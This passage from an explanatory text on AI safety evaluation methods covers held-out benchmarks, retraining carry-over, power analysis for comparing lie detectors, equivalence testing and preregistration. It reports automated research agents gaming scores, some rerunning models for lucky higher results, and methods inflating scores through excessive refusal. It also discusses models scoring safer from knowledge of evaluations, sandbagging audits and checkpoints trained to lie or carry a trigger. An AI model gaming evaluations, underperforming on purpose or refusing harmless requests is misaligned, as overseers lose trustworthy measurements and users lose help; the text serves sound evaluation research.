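Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, show both how badly this can go and how to guard against it. They built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 that look for ways of training small open models to behave better. Each agent proposes a training method, applies it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, receives a score and tries again, for up to 48 hours. The score is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the method closes:

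$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A rise from 0.60 to 0.76, for example, closes 40%.

In one experiment, the agents could see scores from only one prompt-injection benchmark. Prompt injection is when a model wrongly follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. Choosing methods by their score on one benchmark was enough to produce a result that hardly applied outside it.

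The same thing happened with jailbreaks. Three teams of agents each worked against a different benchmark, and each team improved on its own benchmark. When Chen and colleagues ran each team's best method on the three benchmarks that team had not worked against, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

A method could score well by making the model refuse almost everything. On HarmBench, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while the ones they accepted closed 28.6%. The most extreme of the rejected models answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%. An evaluation that measured only harmful answers would have ranked such a model near the top.

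### Held-out methods

The remedy is to keep at least one evaluation method out of training. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues gave the agents three to five benchmarks for each of ten alignment failures. They scored each agent's method by the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 81%, 64% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 48%. They hid a further benchmark from the agents, using the operating system to block access to it.

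When training had several targets at once, the improvements carried over to other tests. For each of the ten failures, the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then audited the models with Petri, the automated auditor that also appears in AuditBench, and the trained models did better for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are good evidence against the simplest form of the problem, in which the model improves only on the tests used to train it.

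A held-out method can reveal more when it differs more from the others. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark tested agents using tools, which is a real change of setting. For power-seeking, it was a set of unseen games from a benchmark that the agents were already working against. A flaw in how that benchmark defines power-seeking would affect both sets of games, so the hidden games couldn't expose it.

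A held-out method also loses its independence once someone uses it to choose between candidates. The agents scored roughly 150 methods for each failure. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the top scorer would look about 5 points better than it was, by luck. Some agents exploited this. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposals, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a higher score. One of these agents described the process as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to pick which leading method to audit, so they count Petri, which they did not use for selection, as the final test.

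The Petri audits also hinted that moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top may have improved the benchmark scores without improving behaviour much. Chen and colleagues audited four prompt-injection methods from different points on the leaderboard, on a scale where 10 is worst. The untrained model scored 8.7, a method near the bottom 7.8, a middling one 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom 8.1, a middling one 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The difference between the last two is well within the margin of error. Because they audited only four methods for each failure, Chen and colleagues present the lack of improvement near the top as a question rather than a finding.

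In a later experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 with Petri's scores as the target. The best result was 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Petri was no longer held out, so the 65% could be inflated in the same way as a benchmark score in the earlier experiments. The agent had to avoid increasing evaluation awareness or refusals of harmless requests, which rules out two ways of inflating the score.

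Held-out methods can't rule out that a model has learned to behave well in tests generally. Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, studied models that had learned about evaluations through training. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, such knowledge may make a model score as safer even when it makes no remark about being tested. Knowing what evaluations look like would raise scores on a hidden benchmark as well as a familiar one, so the gap between them would stay small. Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested wouldn't reveal the effect either. Some of the gains Chen and colleagues report could in principle come from this effect, and they acknowledge that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for behaviour in use.

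### When the method retrains the model

Some methods change the weights on purpose. To check whether a model is hiding an ability, an evaluator may train it on a few good demonstrations and test it again, as the blue team did in the sandbagging auditing game.

If the evaluator then runs a second method on the changed weights, the result describes a different model from the original, a problem called carry-over. Suppose the original model solves 40% of problems when given worked examples in the prompt, and 60% after being trained on demonstrations. If the evaluator trains first and prompts afterwards, the prompted score might be 58%, because the training has already brought out most of the ability.

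| Order | Prompting (%) | Training (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting first | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Training first | 58 | 60 | 2 |
| Average of both orders | 49 | 60 | 11 |

Alternating the order of the two methods cancels steady drift, but not the effect of training on the model. Training first changes the prompted reading, while prompting first leaves the weights unchanged, so no opposite error cancels the change and the average of the two orders is still wrong. Doctors who give patients two drugs in succession face a similar problem, and they wait for the first drug to wear off. Training doesn't wear off, but an evaluator can start each method from a fresh copy of the saved checkpoint and discard the copy afterwards.

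Fresh copies also let the evaluator measure the noise that comes from training, which is easy to overlook. Training is partly random, so two copies trained on the same demonstrations can end up with different abilities. Testing one trained copy ten times doesn't measure this variation. The evaluator has to train several copies, as Chen and colleagues did when they tested each human researcher's proposed method with three random seeds.

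Using a fresh copy of the model prevents carry-over, but the result still describes the altered copy. The 60% estimates what the model can do after training on those demonstrations, and the 40% estimates what it can do with a prompt, so neither is a biased estimate of the other. If a developer plans to publish the weights, the 60% may be the more useful figure, since anyone could do the same training. If users will only reach the model through a chat window, they will never use the trained version that the 60% describes.

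The difference matters more for questions about what a model tends to do, because training can create or remove the tendency. Donnelly and colleagues' copy of Qwen is an example, although they built it to test detectors and not to measure the original. Its training rewarded it for printing a § sign on selected benchmark items and penalised it for printing the sign on selected conversations. When the system prompt identified it as the kind of model that uses the sign, the copy printed § on 5.0% of HarmBench requests and 14.8% of ordinary conversations. The original model remarked on being evaluated in 14.0% of HarmBench answers and 9.5% of ordinary conversations. The copy would therefore suggest that the model recognises ordinary conversations as tests more often than HarmBench requests, while the original's remarks suggest the reverse. The training probably explains some of the disagreement,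 although remarks are also an incomplete measure of whether a model recognises a test.

Running unrelated tests before and after retraining can show whether it changed anything besides its target, but only if the tests are precise enough. Chen and colleagues required each trained model to keep its general abilities. A method failed this requirement only if the trained model's confidence interval fell entirely below the original model's. All ten reported methods passed, even though each lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and five lowered it by 9.5 to 12.0 points. With 200 prompts, the rule could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

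Both models answered the same 200 prompts, so comparing their scores prompt by prompt would be more precise than comparing two separate intervals. If about 60% of answers were correct and the two sets of item scores had a correlation of 0.6, this paired analysis would detect drops of about 6 points from the same data and would have flagged all five.

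## How should a comparison of methods be planned and reported?

Chen and colleagues' check on general abilities could miss a 10-point drop because 200 prompts were too few for their chosen analysis. An evaluator can calculate whether a sample is large enough before collecting any data.

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two methods of detecting deceptive answers. The first, called the reader, is a language model that uses the question and the answer to classify whether the answer is a lie. The second, called the probe, is a classifier that uses the tested model's internal activity while that model answers. Both methods give a yes or a no for every answer.

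The evaluator starts with the estimand. A lie here is a false statement that the model believes to be false, and what the evaluator can compare depends on what is known about each checkpoint:

| Kind of checkpoint | Number | Known about its answers | Quantity compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: trained to lie on some topics | 6 | Which ones are lies | Detection rate |
| Benign: same training without the lies | 6 | They are honest | False-positive rate |
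| Ordinary | 6 | Nothing | Share flagged |

The benign checkpoints are the negative controls. An average gap over all 18 checkpoints would not show which method is better, because flagging more answers is good on the planted lies and bad on the honest answers. The evaluator uses the models' written reasoning to verify the planted lies, so the reader must not see that reasoning, or it would have the evidence behind the reference labels.

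Each of the 18 checkpoints answers the same 800 prompts. The evaluator saves the answers, and both detectors score all of them. On 100 of the prompts, each checkpoint also gives a second answer, and both detectors score the first answer twice. The evaluator uses the repeated scores to estimate the detectors' noise and the second answers to estimate how much the model's answers vary. In total, there are 16,200 answers and 36,000 verdicts.

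Before scoring, the evaluator replaces each checkpoint's name with a random code and removes any text that reveals which model wrote an answer. Gringras did the same for answers that a language model graded, and also removed traces of the scaffold. Blinding made no difference to the 80.7% of results that a program scored by extracting the chosen option. It matters more for human experts, who should label disputed answers without seeing how either detector classified them. The evaluator can't blind a probe but can set its threshold beforehand, using other checkpoints.

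The reader runs on a company's servers and may drift. The evaluator therefore shuffles the answers from all 18 checkpoints into one random order, so that any drift affects the three kinds of checkpoint about equally.

### How many prompts?

The number of shared prompts depends on the gap that the evaluator wants to detect, Δ, and on the share of answers on which the detectors disagree, *q*:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(q-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

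The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a gap that really exists, at 80%. The term *q* − Δ² is the variance of a paired difference, from Wang's shortcut. If the detectors disagree on 7% of answers, a 3-point gap needs

$$\frac{7.84 \times (0.07-0.0009)}{0.0009} \approx 600$$

answers, and a 1-point gap needs about 5,500. The plan has 800 prompts because a planted checkpoint might lie on only three-quarters of them, which would leave 600 lies.

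The evaluator has to guess *q* or measure it in a pilot. A pilot of 100 answers with 7 disagreements gives a 95% confidence interval for *q* of about 3% to 14%. If *q* were 14%, the study would need about 1,200 answers. Disagreement is also likely to be higher on the planted lies, which are hard to catch with existing detectors. If the detectors disagreed on 30% of the lies, a study with 600 lies could detect only gaps of about 6 points or larger.

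Gringras planned with a formula for two separate groups. With 500 cases in each group and a safety rate of 90%, this formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 percentage points. Gringras calls this figure pessimistic because the same cases appeared under every condition. If two conditions share 500 cases and their results differ on 7% of them, the formula for paired data gives a detectable drop of 3.3 percentage points.

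### Why more prompts don't replace more checkpoints

Those 600 answers are enough to detect a 3-point gap between two methods on one checkpoint. A claim about models in general is harder to support because the gap varies from model to model, as the gap between scaffolds did in Messing's agent data.

Suppose the gap between the reader and the probe varies between ordinary checkpoints with a standard deviation of 3 points. With *K* checkpoints and *N* prompts for each, the standard error of the average gap is

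$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03^2 + 0.0691/N}{K}}$$

| Checkpoints | Prompts for each | Answers in total | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 3,600 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 150 | 900 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 600 | 3,600 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 36,000 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 150 | 3,600 | 0.8 |

With six checkpoints, using ten times as many prompts reduces the standard error by only 0.1 points, and no number of prompts would bring it below 1.2 points. Spreading the original 3,600 answers over 24 checkpoints instead reduces it to 0.8 points.

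The plan's six ordinary checkpoints are therefore too few to support a general claim about a 3-point gap. With six checkpoints, a 95% interval extends about 2.6 standard errors, or 3.3 points, either side of the average gap, so an average gap of 3 points would not be significant. The evaluator would need about a dozen checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap. The evaluator can either add checkpoints or limit the claim to the six tested.

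The table assumes that each checkpoint has its own random draw of prompts. If all checkpoints answer the same prompts, a prompt that only the reader tends to flag will affect every checkpoint, and adding checkpoints won't average out its effect. If half of the prompt-related variance were shared by all checkpoints in this way, the standard error would be 1.7 points for 24 checkpoints sharing 150 prompts, compared with 1.5 points for six checkpoints sharing 600. An evaluator with many checkpoints and few prompts per checkpoint should therefore draw different prompts for each. The comparison between the detectors remains paired because both still score the same answers.

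### Showing that two methods agree

Finding no significant gap doesn't show that the detectors agree, since a study with ten prompts would probably find none either. In an equivalence test, the evaluator sets a margin in advance, the largest gap that would not matter, and claims agreement only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within it. A 90% interval is usually used because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

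Suppose an evaluator counts two methods as equivalent if their results differ by less than 2 percentage points. The methods disagree on 7% of 600 answers, and the measured gap is 0.5 points, with a 90% interval from −1.3 to 2.3. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also extends past 2, so the evaluator can't claim equivalence. If the true gap were zero, the evaluator would need about 1,500 answers for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points, and about 6,000 to show it within 1 point.

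Gringras registered an equivalence margin of 2 points. The ReAct scaffold lowered pooled safety by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin, so the effect was probably real but too small to matter by that standard. On questions of fact about AI, changing the answer format lowered the score by 1.0 point. This change was not statistically significant, but Gringras does not claim equivalence either.

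Zhu and Zhang recommend requiring the whole confidence interval to lie inside the margin, although the rule they had registered for their own repeated tests applied only to the estimate. In their first round, same-day and different-day agreement differed by 0.5 points, well inside their 3-point margin, but the confidence interval extended beyond it. In the second round, which had five days of data instead of two, the whole interval was inside the margin.

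The margin should be based on the decision the readings will inform. If a 2-point difference could move a model across a release limit, a 3-point margin is too wide. Zhu and Zhang suggest basing the margin on the noise in a pilot, which suits a test of whether one grader is stable. But in a comparison of two methods, this would give the noisiest methods the widest margin and make them the easiest to declare equivalent.

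The detectors can also flag different answers even when their flag rates are equal. An evaluator who wants to use the probe instead of the reader to judge individual answers needs a second limit, on the share of answers where the two disagree.

### Registering the plan and testing it first

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, exclusions and planned analysis, with a date, before collecting the data. Without it, an evaluator can choose the analysis after seeing which one gives the better result. Gringras listed 29 choices an analyst could make in the scaffold study and tried 384 combinations of nine of them in an exploratory analysis. Having a second copy of the model criticise the first one's answer lowered safety by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but significantly improved it in 74.2% of the exploratory combinations.

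Zhu and Zhang could also choose between measures when they repeated their rankings a day later. They could have reported that the grader was nearly stable, based on the share of top choices or of pairs that stayed the same. But they had already committed to using the share of identical rankings, with a threshold of 99%, so they reported a failure.

An evaluator can still correct mistakes after registering. Gringras discovered that the questions registered as a test of sycophancy didn't test a safety property, so he added a proper sycophancy test in an addendum to the registration and kept the original questions as a control. Gringras also replaced the registered statistical model and reported this as a deviation, so readers can judge whether the changes favoured a particular result.

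But preregistration can't make a bad threshold useful. Zhu and Zhang ended two campaigns because their grader failed thresholds that, they concluded afterwards, no grader of that kind could have met. They had fixed both without measuring the quantities involved. They now recommend three steps:

1. Run a pilot to measure the grader's noise and how far apart the answers are that it has to tell apart.
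2. Simulate how often a healthy grader and a degraded one would pass the proposed threshold.
3. Freeze the threshold only if the healthy grader passes at least 90% of the time and the degraded one at most 10%.

In the lie-detection plan, the evaluator might require the reader to repeat its own verdicts on 200 answers. Suppose a properly working reader repeats 97% of its verdicts and a degraded one repeats 90%.

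| Required agreement (%) | Healthy reader passes (%) | Degraded reader passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 6 | 0 |
| 95 | 96 | 1 |
| 90 | 100 | 56 |

The 99% requirement would reject a healthy reader 94% of the time, and the 90% requirement would accept a degraded reader more than half the time. Only the 95% requirement satisfies Zhu and Zhang's rule. The simulation can't determine what counts as healthy, because that depends on how much disagreement is acceptable in the comparison.

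Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their call volume, roughly 1,000 calls out of 52,988, would have exposed both unreachable thresholds. The saving in money would have been proportionally smaller, since the 1,000-call test that revealed the problem with the 99% threshold cost about 3 yuan, a tenth of the 31 yuan spent on the two campaigns. The researchers also made this estimate after they had learned which quantities to measure, and a pilot would not have helped an evaluator who measured the wrong ones.

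Pilot data should stay out of the final analysis. If an evaluator has adjusted the reader's instructions until the reader does well on 100 answers, those answers can't count as evidence that the reader works.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers precision best and sensitivity least. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-3. The report sets out a statistical model for benchmark results. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, it separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two AI models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

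The report recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, a kind of regression that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. The regression also separates item variance from repeat variance. For example, a group of models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables and one in formal logic. Their results on any one question were more consistent for the table problems, but those problems differed more from one another. These estimates all concern precision, though the difficulty estimates can also point to faulty questions, which may reveal some bias. They can't supply a reference value.

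NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers how to choose and run automated benchmarks, and how to analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) invited comments on the draft until 31 March. The draft aims to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. Reproducibility concerns precision, and bias is part of validity. A study of whether a probe can find planted lies is outside the draft's scope, because it is not an automated benchmark. A newer draft, AI 200-2, describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

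*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes furthest in addressing bias. The Network is the renamed group of government institutes that ran the joint testing exercises. The document says outside evaluators should check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests prediction-powered inference, the correction with expert labels described earlier. For precision, it recommends repeated trials, error bars and, where possible, a power analysis to choose the number of items. It also describes preregistration as best practice and says evaluators should have draft reports approved before they start work on the model.

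On sensitivity, the document warns against benchmarks too easy or too hard to separate models, and its power analysis is relevant to the smallest detectable difference. It doesn't call for testing a method on models with known faults. It also excludes red-team tests and tests of how a model tends to behave, so most of the safety evaluations discussed here, including the lie-detection plan, are outside its scope.

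As a starting point, the document suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune the method and 20% to 30% for the final result. This split could conflict with the required sample size, because an evaluator who needs 600 prompts for the final comparison would need 2,000 to 3,000 in total. The document calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute numbers matter more. With a large pool, the evaluator should work out the size of the final set first and tune on the rest.

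### Is it worth the cost?

Small evaluators may object that they don't have the resources to do all this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges the problem but leaves open what these evaluators should prioritise and whether versions of an evaluation that use fewer resources count as good practice.

In the lie-detection plan, the automated scoring is probably not the main expense. The reader's 18,000 verdicts would cost 54 yuan at the price of Zhu and Zhang's repeated tests, about 0.003 yuan per call. A stronger grader reading long answers could cost a hundred times as much and still be cheap compared with training 12 special checkpoints and verifying the lies. The analysis needn't cost much either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes free software that takes a spreadsheet of scores and returns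 confidence intervals, widened to allow for several comparisons at once.

An evaluator who has to cut something should therefore choose what to cut based on the claim the study is meant to support. For a claim about models in general, cutting the prompts from 600 to 150 on each of six checkpoints raises the standard error only from 1.3 to 1.5 points if each checkpoint has its own prompts, but the same cut doubles the standard error for a claim about one checkpoint. Dropping the planted and benign checkpoints would save the most money, but the study could then measure only relative bias, not whether either detector finds lies.

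The objection is stronger for agents, whose runs can take hours, and for developers who have to decide on a release within days. In those cases the full comparison may be impractical, and the evaluator should make a narrower claim. Reporting that claim properly takes little work. Of the 24 items on Zhu and Zhang's reporting checklist, eight need only automatic logging, nine need only writing, and seven need a pilot. An evaluator who can't fill in an item can write "unmeasured", so that readers know what is missing.

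### What a report must state

- The estimand for each kind of checkpoint, including the number of attempts per prompt and what counts as a positive.
- How the evaluator identified each model and grader: by name only, by a fixed version from the provider, or by a hash of the weights.
- The number of checkpoints, prompts, answers and repeats, with every exclusion and the reason for it. The total number of requests is not a sample size.
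- Each method's verdict on each item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, argue that a rigorous science of evaluation depends on such data. If publishing the items would be dangerous, coded verdicts are enough to recalculate a paired interval.
- The gap between the methods on each checkpoint, with an interval, and whether that interval covers new answers, new prompts or new models.
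- How closely each method agrees with itself on the same saved answers.
- The detection rate and false-positive rate, the number of planted and benign checkpoints behind them, and how the evaluator verified the planted property.
- The equivalence margin and any pass thresholds, the date on which the evaluator fixed them, and every later change to the plan.
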